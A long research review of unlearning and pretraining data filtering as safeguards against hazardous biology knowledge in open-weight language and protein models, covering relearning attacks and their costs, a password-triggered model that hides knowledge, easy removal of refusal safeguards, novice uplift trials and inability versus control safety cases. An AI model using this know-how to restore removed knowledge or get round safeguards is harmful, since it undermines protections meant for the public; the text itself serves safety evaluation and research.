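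So BECON made relearning harder within this budget, although 36% suggests that the protection had begun to wear off. Another experiment in the same paper indicates what a larger budget can do. Nguyen and colleagues trained a BECON-protected Llama-2-7B on harmful instructions and found that 1.0% of its responses to malicious prompts were harmful after five passes, 27.5% after 20 and 50.2% after 50. These percentages can't be used to estimate how quickly biology knowledge would return, because the experiment measured willingness to comply. But the defense works the same way in both cases, and the researchers conclude that it slows harmful training without preventing it.

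### Cost of recovery

A statement that a method "resists relearning" means little without the budget. TAR passes or fails depending on the learning rate, and BECON's protection weakens as the number of examples grows. A more useful result is the lowest cost at which an evaluator restored a stated level of accuracy:

R(τ) = the lowest cost(a) among attacks a in A for which accuracy after a is at least τ

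Here τ is the target accuracy and A is the set of attacks that the evaluator tried. Attacks that destroy the model's general abilities should not count. For a target of 60%, the table gives R = 23 steps for RMU and 66 for TAR, compared with 10 for the original model. These figures are upper limits on the number of steps an attacker would need, since an attack that the evaluator did not try may take fewer steps.

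The missing baseline is the amount of training needed to teach the subject to a model that never learned it. If an unlearned model needs nearly as much, an attacker gains little from whatever traces remain. If it needs only a small fraction of that amount, most of the knowledge was probably still there. In the comparison by Rosati and colleagues, a model trained on filtered data took 126 steps at the highest rate, more than five times as many as the RMU model, although the two were different models with different starting scores.

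Training steps are usually a small part of the effort of retraining a model. Ataee and Triantafillou completed each unlearning run, with up to 500 batches of text, in about 10 to 15 minutes on one machine with three processors. At that speed, a few dozen training steps on a model of similar size take almost no time.

Data is likely to be a bigger obstacle. An attacker who needs the forget set has to find specialist literature and know which parts matter, whereas anyone can download school mathematics problems. A method that fails after unrelated training therefore protects less than one that fails only after training on hazardous texts, even if both fail after the same number of steps. The attacker's skill also matters, since undoing SpecDef requires understanding how it works.

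Knowledge that is hard to recover through retraining may still be in the model. SpecDef leaves the model's outputs practically unchanged, so it removes nothing. A comment on Roger's post describes a more extreme possibility, in which a model resists further training and gives hazardous answers only when the prompt contains a password. A relearning test would find no knowledge in such a model, although all of it would still be in the weights.

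For an open-weight release, how much effort attackers need to recover the knowledge may matter more than whether any trace of it remains. The developer can't make recovery harder after publishing the weights, and a new attack could make it easier at any time. Rosati and colleagues defeated the ten earlier defenses with only five learning rates, so a developer who reports that recovery is hard should also report how many attacks and settings the evaluators tried.

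## Models that never learned: experiments with filtered training data

Researchers can count how many training steps it takes to restore an unlearned model's biology score, but the count means little unless they know how many steps an otherwise identical model would need if it had never learned the subject. To make that comparison, they have to train a model from scratch on data that leaves out the dangerous documents.

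### A reference for ignorance

Besides its use in relearning tests, a filtered model lets researchers measure how a model without the hazardous knowledge scores. Most unlearning papers compare their results with an assumed value for this score, usually 25%. The developers of a filtered model don't have to infer from its answers that it lacks the knowledge, because they kept the relevant documents out of its training data.

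*Position* (2026) argues that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too loosely and proposes making this comparison the standard. If D is the training data and F the documents to forget, the reference is a model trained with the same settings on everything in D except F (written D \ F). Unlearning is more successful the more closely the unlearned model behaves like the reference. If the unlearned model can do something that the reference can't, some influence of F remains. Unlearning should also preserve the abilities that the reference has. A forgetting score can't show when unlearning has removed one of these abilities, because readers take lower accuracy as better however low it goes.

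A reference model trained on filtered data only approximates a model with no hazardous knowledge, since filters miss some documents and models generalize from what remains. Producing it also requires a second training run.

### Building the filtered models

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more scientific papers and worked examples of tasks. One run took about five days on 128 H100 processors, and the computing contract for all the runs cost $476,000. The researchers repeated a little of the text left after filtering so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. Differences between them therefore can't come from the amount of training.

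The filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 scientific terms, which Llama 3.3 70B extracted from papers in WMDP's biology forget set. About 92% of the web pages were not flagged. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, estimates the probability that a flagged document is hazardous. The researchers kept a flagged document in the training data only if this probability was below about 1%.

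The strong filter skips the classifier and removes everything the list flags, which was 8.42% of the web pages and 9.36% of the documents in the final phase. The weak filter treats the web pages the same way but adds the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. On test documents, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Running both the list and the classifier on all the data added only 0.83% to the computing needed for training.

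### Results by test format

The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The robust subset leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In cloze scoring, the model isn't shown the options.

| Test | Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Robust subset | 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
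| Cloze subset | 1,076 | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

The damage to general knowledge was small. MMLU accuracy fell from 44.9% to 43.2% with the strong filter and hardly changed with the weak one.

The strongly filtered model did no better than guessing on the cloze subset, but it answered 39.9% of the questions on the full multiple-choice test correctly, about 190 more than we would expect from guessing. The earlier estimate for a model without the hazardous knowledge was 25% to about 46%, and this result puts the figure near 40% for a model of this size and training. Zephyr scored 31.2% after RMU. The two models differ too much for an exact comparison, but RMU may well have pushed Zephyr's accuracy below what it would have scored if it had never learned the material.

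With scores corrected for guessing, the strong filter removed 46% of the model's apparent knowledge on the full set, 47% on the robust subset and all of it on the cloze subset. General biology knowledge and leftover cues in the questions may explain some of what remains on the multiple-choice tests. The cloze test can't rule out a small remainder of knowledge, because even the unfiltered model scores close to chance on it.

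One attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried suggests that much of the filtered models' remaining multiple-choice score comes from skill at taking tests. They altered the models' internal activity so that the models answered 32 practice questions correctly. This was surprisingly effective at raising the models' multiple-choice accuracy but did not raise their cloze scores. The researchers suspect that the alteration taught the models general tricks for choosing among options. If it had uncovered hidden biology knowledge, we would expect the cloze scores to rise too.

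They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which they applied to the unfiltered model after training. The circuit-broken model scored slightly lower on multiple choice, and the filtered model scored slightly lower on cloze scoring. If we take the filtered model as the reference, the circuit-broken model's lower multiple-choice score may reflect the loss of abilities that an ignorant model keeps, such as ruling out options that make no sense, rather than more forgetting. Its higher cloze score suggests that it still gives correct answers more probability than a model that never read about them. Someone who compared the two models by multiple choice alone would therefore probably pick the wrong one as more ignorant.

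### How good the filter has to be

Anthropic tried filtering on its own models and got a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a model of "medium" size, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report this as a 33% reduction, because they measure from the 25% expected from guessing:

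(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

They found no significant drop on any of their tests of harmless abilities, including chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* achieved a 46% reduction on the full biology set.

The 33% figure depends heavily on what score counts as no knowledge, because the model started less than nine points above chance. If a model without the knowledge would score 30% by using cues in the test, then filtering removed 2.9 of 3.7 points, or 78% of the real knowledge. Chen and colleagues would need a version of the test with fewer cues to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

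A classifier's test score is a poor guide to what a model will learn from the filtered data. The team compared six ways of detecting harmful documents, using artificial examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, did best, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed documents and false alarms) of 0.96 out of 1. A much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on all the data. But when the team used the two in sequence to filter real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazard questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

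OpenAI got a similar result with gpt-oss. It had reduced the amount of hazardous biology in that model's training data more than it had for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities. Wallace and colleagues expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology tests as a result, but found that its performance was "not off trend". So a developer's statement that it filtered the data doesn't establish that the model lacks hazardous knowledge.

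Using WMDP to judge these filters is also a problem. O'Brien and colleagues took their keywords from a collection that includes papers behind the benchmark's questions. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on documents they had generated from WMDP questions. Both filters are therefore likely to work best on the subjects WMDP covers, and a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge of subjects the benchmark leaves out.

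*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies labeling as the critical difficulty, because nobody can check hundreds of millions of documents by hand. It proposes steering hazardous knowledge into a chosen set of weights during training and then deleting those weights. The method is meant to tolerate labeling errors better than filtering does.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. This reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. The effect grew with model size, and for their largest models they report that filtering slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in training compute.

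### Resistance to further training

The strongest evidence that filtered models lack hazardous knowledge comes from training them further on harmless text. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their accuracy on hazardous biology, while the filtered models' accuracy did not change. The filtered models apparently had no stored knowledge for unrelated text to bring back, so an attacker would need texts on hazardous biology to teach it to them.

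The researchers then trained the models on the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, going through the set twice over 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models substantially resisted attacks of up to this size. Earlier defenses had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

"Resistance" is open to interpretation. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the 10,000 steps as roughly what it takes to recover the lost performance, and estimate that the computing would cost under $100. They base this on the 17 hours the attacks took on two H200 processors. If that time covered all four training runs in the experiment, one full run needs about 10 processor-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. They add that the estimate assumes the attacker already has a suitable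 set of texts and knows how to train a model.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that the amount of training is small in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think the data could be a bigger obstacle, because collecting good texts might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. Texts on truly hazardous subjects might be harder to collect than WMDP's deliberately milder ones, but nobody has measured how much harder.

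The number of steps also depends on how the attacker trains. Rosati and colleagues used a higher learning rate to get a model trained on filtered data past 60% accuracy in 126 steps. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises a more basic objection, based on the *Deep Ignorance* models. A model's weights can be rescaled without changing its outputs, but the scale affects how fast the model learns. By changing the scale, the researchers made the unfiltered model slower to retrain than the filtered one. Slow retraining therefore doesn't directly measure how much information the filter removed.

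This counts against stronger statements about durability, though it doesn't undermine the result with Wikipedia text, where the filtered models gained nothing. When the University of Oxford (2025) announced the study, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim is too strong, because a model that can learn ordinary biology can learn hazardous biology from the right texts, and later work suggests that doing so takes little computing.

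### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

An attacker who has the right texts may be able to put them in the model's prompt instead of retraining it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The closed-book version showed a model only the question, while the open-book version also included the abstract, which contained the answer.

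The filtered models did well on the open-book version. Circuit-broken models did badly, even with the answer in the prompt, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from. The two methods therefore complement each other, since filtering keeps the knowledge out of the weights and circuit breaking makes it harder for the model to use knowledge from elsewhere. Models with both defenses were also more resistant to prompts that contained solved examples.

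But when the researchers combined retraining with supplied text, every defense they tested failed. The retraining presumably undid the circuit breaking, so the model could process the abstract normally. No tested model therefore satisfied the third claim in the case for release, that nobody can easily restore the knowledge or supply it from outside.

It is less clear how much this helps an attacker. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, so the open-book test measures reading comprehension more than biological skill. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document can also read it without a model. That is a good argument when the user only needs to look something up, but a weaker one when the user doesn't understand the documents, as with Bogen and colleagues' example of a person who needs help with the finer points of a recipe.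 A better test would measure whether a filtered model can explain or combine supplied documents in ways that a novice could not.

The ability to use supplied text can be an advantage in a closed model. A company could train a model without the hazardous material, then connect it to a database of that material only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. The publisher of an open-weight model can't control what users put into the prompt.

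Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behavior. O'Brien and colleagues tested two smaller models from another team, one trained without toxic and harmful text. Retraining this filtered model to comply with harmful requests was only slightly harder than retraining the unfiltered one, and the filtered model was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. They suggest that models learn specific facts from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a willingness to comply doesn't depend on precise information. A developer would still need refusal training or another safeguard against harmful requests that require no special knowledge.

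### Protein and genome models

The other main evidence on durability comes from models trained on biological sequences. A protein language model treats a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns to fill in hidden letters. Researchers use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish these models' weights, and their preferred safeguard is filtering the training data. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes many viral proteins, and the data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants.

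Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested data filtering on ESM-2, a widely used design for protein models. They trained versions from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the data. Because each filtered model had an unfiltered counterpart of the same size, they could measure how much capability filtering removed and how much further training was needed to restore it.

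At every model size, filtering made the models worse at filling in viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with model size, because the unfiltered models improved faster. A slightly less strict filter prevented about two-thirds of the improvement from the smallest model to the largest in predicting the effects of viral mutations, but almost none of the improvement for other proteins.

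One virus family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 78% of the largest model's loss in ability to fill in viral proteins. The unfiltered models were best at this family, so filtering could reduce performance most there. For some other families, filtering barely changed the predictions about mutations. An average over all viruses can hide these differences, just as a total WMDP score can hide a category of knowledge that a model kept.

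Further training on the excluded proteins reversed the effect, bringing every model back to about the level of its unfiltered counterpart. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), which the researchers convert to between $47 and $79 of computing. By the same conversion, recovery cost about $14 at 650 million parameters and a little over $1 at 150 million. They think this rising cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models, though they have no measurements above 3 billion parameters. Mutation predictions in the largest model recovered for less, about $16 to $23.

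Some of the ability returned even without viral data. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model on measured effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model, and 33% on a separate set of viral proteins. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filtered one remained behind. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, training on Wikipedia text restored nothing.

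Evo 2 recovered even more quickly. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes BioRiskEval, a set of tests that they and others applied to the version with 7 billion parameters. After 50 steps of training on related viruses, which took less than an hour on one H100 processor, the model could predict the sequences of an excluded type of virus about as well as harmless sequences from its original training. The researchers also found that simple classifiers could extract information about viral mutations from the model's internal activity without further training of the model.

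This second result is weaker evidence than it may seem. The researchers had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they used a 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model. ESM-2 is relatively poor at predicting viral mutations, which makes matching it a low bar. Wei and colleagues say that Evo 2's predictions of mutation effects had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the measured effects, far too low for reliable misuse. Their data on how severe a disease a virus causes covered only influenza A. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), the paper behind the tests, argues against relying on filtering as the only defense, but doesn't claim that filtering is completely ineffective.

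### Why the findings differ

*Deep Ignorance* reports substantial resistance to retraining, and the ESM-2 study reports that filtering is not durable. The amounts of training behind these conclusions are surprisingly similar. A common estimate of training cost is 6 operations per parameter per token, which for *Deep Ignorance* gives

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 12.6 exaFLOPs

This is slightly less than the 14 to 24 exaFLOPs that restored the largest ESM-2 model. That model also needed more tokens, roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion compared with 305 million, although a token is one amino acid in a protein model and a word or part of a word in a text model. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as durable. O'Brien and colleagues judged their models against earlier defenses that failed within a few hundred steps, while Maiwald and colleagues judged theirs against what an attacker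 could afford.

The two teams also used different measures. Both trained for a fixed number of steps, but Maiwald and colleagues looked for the point at which a model's predictions became as good as those of its unfiltered counterpart, while O'Brien and colleagues tracked scores on WMDP, a question test. A text model can learn a great deal from 24,453 papers without learning the particular facts that WMDP covers, whereas a protein model that gets better at predicting some proteins from a virus family will almost automatically do better on others from that family.

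This points to a difference in the tasks. Many WMDP questions test individual facts, which a model can't infer from unrelated facts. Predicting proteins depends on regularities that many proteins share, so a model can learn much of what it needs from permitted data and then adapt quickly. The improvement after training on non-viral mutations fits this explanation. But when Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some virus families, the damage was mostly limited to those families, which suggests the models learn a good deal separately for each one. Evo 2's rapid improvement came from closer relatives of the excluded viruses, so both results could be right if the regularities extend to near relatives but not much further.

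Attackers would also find hazardous texts much harder to find and select than protein sequences. Most protein sequences are public and already in a standard form, so Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of collecting them out of their estimate. If getting the data is the main obstacle, filtering may protect text models better than protein models even when the computing costs are the same.

The role of model size is still unclear. Filtering had larger effects on larger models in both the ESM-2 study and Rathi and Radford's work on text. To recover, larger models in the ESM-2 study needed training equal to a larger share of their original training data, but Rathi and Radford found that larger text models needed a smaller share. All of these models are small compared with current ones, and Maiwald and colleagues trained each of theirs only once, so some of the differences between sizes could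 be chance.

A fairer comparison would use the same definition of recovery for text and protein models, a range of training settings, and an unfiltered counterpart for every filtered model. It would also measure missing knowledge and slow learning separately, since a recent experiment suggests they are different. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained text models on data without medical texts, and for some of them added occasional training steps that lowered the probability of such texts. At 1 billion parameters, a model with these extra steps needed over 20 times as much medical text as one with filtering alone to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. Neither model had learned medicine in the ordinary way, so the difference must come largely from how easily they could learn it afterward. It is still unknown whether the added resistance would hold up against an attacker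 who varies the training settings, as Rosati and colleagues did with ten earlier defenses.

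## From knowledge to harm: trials with people and expert testing

A model that never learned a dangerous subject is safer to release only if knowledge of that subject would have helped someone cause harm. The fifth claim in the case for release is that the model gives an attacker no meaningful help without this knowledge. Researchers have to study people to test this claim, because the same answer may help one person but not another.

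### Why low and high scores mean different things

The Center for AI Safety and its partners treat knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for helping an attacker. They therefore draw a stronger conclusion from a low WMDP score, which suggests that a model can't help, than from a high one, which leaves open whether it can.

The faults in the benchmark create the opposite asymmetry, because a high score is better evidence that a model has the knowledge than a low score is that it lacks it. A developer who uses a low score to argue for release has to show that the model really lacks the knowledge before the Center's argument can apply.

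That argument also has a gap, because users can supply the knowledge themselves and ask only for help in applying it. A model might also help by running specialist software. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents, language models that can act on a computer, could begin to use such tools, and that this could lower the expertise people need. The WMDP team's evidence that lower scores mean less dangerous models came from a check with private questions, which didn't involve any users.

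### Tests of practical knowledge

Some newer tests come closer to the problems people face in a laboratory. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, describes the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) as covering laboratory methods and troubleshooting while leaving out explicitly hazardous material. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions. The report counts 279, of which 172 require images. Beam's developer used only the text questions, so its VCT results, like WMDP results, can't show whether a model could diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph.

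VCT is also harder to pass by guessing. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on a version in which each question has 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Someone who flips a coin for each statement will get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024. But a model can judge nine statements out of ten correctly and still get no credit, so a low VCT score can hide a good deal of partial knowledge.

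The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has the same format but focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons, so it is more relevant than WMDP to the fourth claim, that the test questions represent the truly hazardous knowledge.

Models do very well on these questions. Zhang and colleagues cite VCT's creators, who found that the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even in the virologists' own specialties. But Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write such questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or notice when the answer is wrong. The questions also can't test manual skill.

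Other tests use tasks instead of questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents biological work to do on a computer, such as designing DNA fragments and programming a laboratory robot. It lists unlearning among the possible safeguards, but unlearning a forget set of scientific papers may do little to remove an ability that depends mostly on general programming and reasoning.

### Novices with models at a computer

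Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of digital biology tasks, with and without language models. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the longer coding tasks, each in only one of the two conditions.

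On VCT, the novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the novices' score rose from 10.4% to 41.3% with models, compared with 31.0% for experts. The researchers describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate overall, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer, whereas accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

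A model's benchmark score can overstate or understate how well people will do when using it, even on the same questions. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2%, but novices using them scored 25.3%. On the human pathogen test, the two results were almost equal. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, models alone averaged 10.7%, while novices using them scored 27.8%.

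The main exception to the improvement was a long virology task, on which novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage because nobody needed help finding the information. If they are right, models helped mainly by supplying knowledge, and removing that knowledge through unlearning could make them much less helpful. But participants had also accidentally received incomplete instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this one result isn't enough to show whether the researchers are right.

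Most of the written results come from only ten people, and all participants knew whether they had access to a model. Still, the improvements on VCT and the human pathogen test are large. Refusals did little to hinder participants with models, 89.6% of whom showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong's team ran a randomized trial to find out whether this kind of help carries over to physical work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience used harmless materials to work on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off.

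Participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models, but no laboratory instruction. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If models had raised the odds of success as much as in the digital trial (an odds ratio of 4.16), about 17 of the 77 people with models would have completed the sequence, instead of four. An effect that large lies outside the interval, so the improvement at a computer did not fully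 carry over to the laboratory.

Some results suggested a smaller benefit. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059), though it was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The researchers also divided four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the share of people reaching a step was higher in the group with models for 21 of them.

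Growing cells is a basic skill with many harmless uses, so a developer would want an unlearned model to still be able to help with it. If models help novices most with this skill, unlearning could succeed completely and still leave much of that help in place.

Models had more trouble helping people assemble DNA. People with models requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the correct ones, because the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, but this comparison is weaker than the one between the groups because people were not assigned to different amounts of use.

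### What the trial can exclude

Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues decided after seeing the data to also combine the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

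The interval includes a drop in success of about a quarter, no effect, and a doubling of success. The researchers put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%, but the evidence is far from conclusive. Effects much larger than 2.6 times are unlikely for these tasks, people and models. In absolute terms, the 95% interval for the core sequence runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9.

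The trial could have missed a real benefit from models, so the main result doesn't show that they don't help. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The internet group's actual rate was much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

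The age of the models matters too. Most were available by June 2025, and GPT-5 was added only in the later weeks of the trial. The wrong DNA sequences came from the models, so better models could remove that obstacle without any change in the people using them. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make fewer such errors, and warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested only novices. Experts can spot a wrong answer and ask better questions, so they might gain more.

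Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how, usually learned from a teacher or by practice. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The laboratory trial partly supports their view. More than half of the internet group grew cells without a teacher, although researchers often assume that this task depends on tacit knowledge. But nearly everyone failed to complete all three core tasks, so most novices do face real obstacles within eight weeks. The average result doesn't rule out rare successes, and five people completed all three tasks without any model.

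### Open-weight models and the rest of the attack

RAND, an American research organization, tested several open-weight models for biological risk in a 2026 study led by molecular biologist Steph Guerra. Her team found that these models were about as capable as the leading ones, and that removing the safeguards that make them refuse certain questions was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

Guerra also cautions that getting information from a model is one small step in an attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. A model might help at several of these stages, or motivate someone to begin, and she says it is "really hard to test the end-to-end risk". Researchers therefore rely on partial tests, which she calls snapshots. A forgetting score, VCT and the trial by Hong and colleagues are all snapshots, and combining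 their results doesn't give the probability of an attack.

She thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not slow down a sophisticated state weapons program. By the same reasoning, unlearning would matter most for people with little expertise, so trials with novices are the right place to look for its effect. But it would add little protection if those people could already download an equally capable model that still has the hazardous knowledge.

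### The missing trial

Neither trial included an unlearned model, and no published trial with people appears to have compared one with its original. Developers of open-weight models often skip simpler checks too. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 open-weight model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation standards, and most met none.

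To fill the gap, researchers could randomly assign novices to the original model, the unlearned model or no model. They would remove refusals from both models, so that any difference in results between those two groups came from the unlearning. Everyone would have internet access, so participants could paste documents into the unlearned model, as real users could. Researchers would not need to tell participants which model they had, which would avoid a weakness of both existing trials, although participants might guess if unlearning had damaged the model and it produced gibberish.

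A trial can show whether unlearning removes a model's help only if the original model helps people with the task. The small models common in unlearning research may be too weak to do that. The task should also depend on the knowledge that the researchers remove. They could use a harmless specialty as a substitute for a dangerous one, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine, and have participants carry out a procedure from it.

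We can estimate how many people such a trial needs from the completion rates p₁ and p₂ expected with the two models:

n per group = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two constants give a 90% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the standard Hong and colleagues used to plan their trial.

| Completion with original model | Completion with unlearned model | People per group |
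|---|---|---|
| 40.4% | 18.8% | 72 |
| 20% | 10% | 214 |
| 10% | 5% | 471 |

The first row uses the completion rates that Hong and colleagues expected in their two groups, from which they calculated that they needed about 75 people per group. The last row is more realistic given the rates they observed. If unlearning halved the completion rate from 10% to 5%, comparing the two models would take about 940 people in total, six times as many as in the 2025 trial.

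A difference between the models would show that unlearning reduced the help, but release depends on how much help remains. To measure that, researchers have to compare the unlearned model with the internet alone. If 6.6% of people would complete the task in either case, ruling out a benefit of more than 5 percentage points would take about 420 people per group, by a similar calculation. Three groups of 471 would be enough for each comparison, or 1,413 people before allowing for dropouts. If each person attended as many sessions as Hong's schedule offered, they would spend about 220,000 hours in the laboratory in total.

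A digital trial would be a cheaper first step. Researchers would need about 112 people per group to detect a fall in accuracy from 17% to 5% if each person answered one question, and probably fewer if each answered many. If people did just as well with the unlearned model as with the original, the developer would have good reason to doubt the unlearning before anyone paid for laboratory work.

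## How developers have used such evidence in release decisions

Developers have had to make release decisions without a trial of this kind. They test the model itself and then argue either that it can't cause serious harm or that it could but their safeguards prevent it. OpenAI made the first argument when it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. It has made the second for its leading closed models since then.

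### Inability and control

The first is the inability argument, which *Safety case template for frontier AI* summarizes as the claim that a system can't do something "even absent any safeguards". The second, the control argument, is only that the system can't do it while the existing safeguards are in place. In an example from *Safety Cases*, an AI system could develop a weapon of mass destruction if it had unrestricted internet access, but a monitoring system prevents it from doing so.

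The two arguments need different tests. For an inability argument, evaluators have to remove the safeguards and see what the model can do at its most capable. For a control argument, they test whether anyone can get past the safeguards, and the developer also has to show that the safeguards will stay in place. *Safety Cases* says developers should justify their assumptions, including that outsiders can't get hold of the weights, so a developer who publishes the weights can't make this kind of control argument.

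An inability argument begins with a red team, a group that plays the attackers, listing the ways someone could use the unrestricted model to cause a catastrophe. The team then designs proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do for any of these to work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* describes a similar approach, in which a developer divides the claim of inability into capability "red lines" and looks for evidence that the system crosses none of them. The paper presents this only as an illustration and doesn't claim that such a case would be sound.

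The red team also has to be about as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause harm, which is difficult to establish. It will probably miss some methods, such as better scaffolding (software that helps a model use tools or work through a long task). *Safety Cases* suggests that a developer could argue that improvements in scaffolding will be small, or could watch for them and reassess the model. Reassessment is much less useful for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw the model after release.

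*Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends starting with the least demanding attacks. If a model can't help a technically skilled non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, it is unlikely to help much with a harder attack. This reasoning works for a model that is weak in general, but less well for one that has had knowledge removed. Unlearning could make a model fail easy virology questions while remaining excellent at harder work in neighboring fields, so evaluators would have to test those fields separately.

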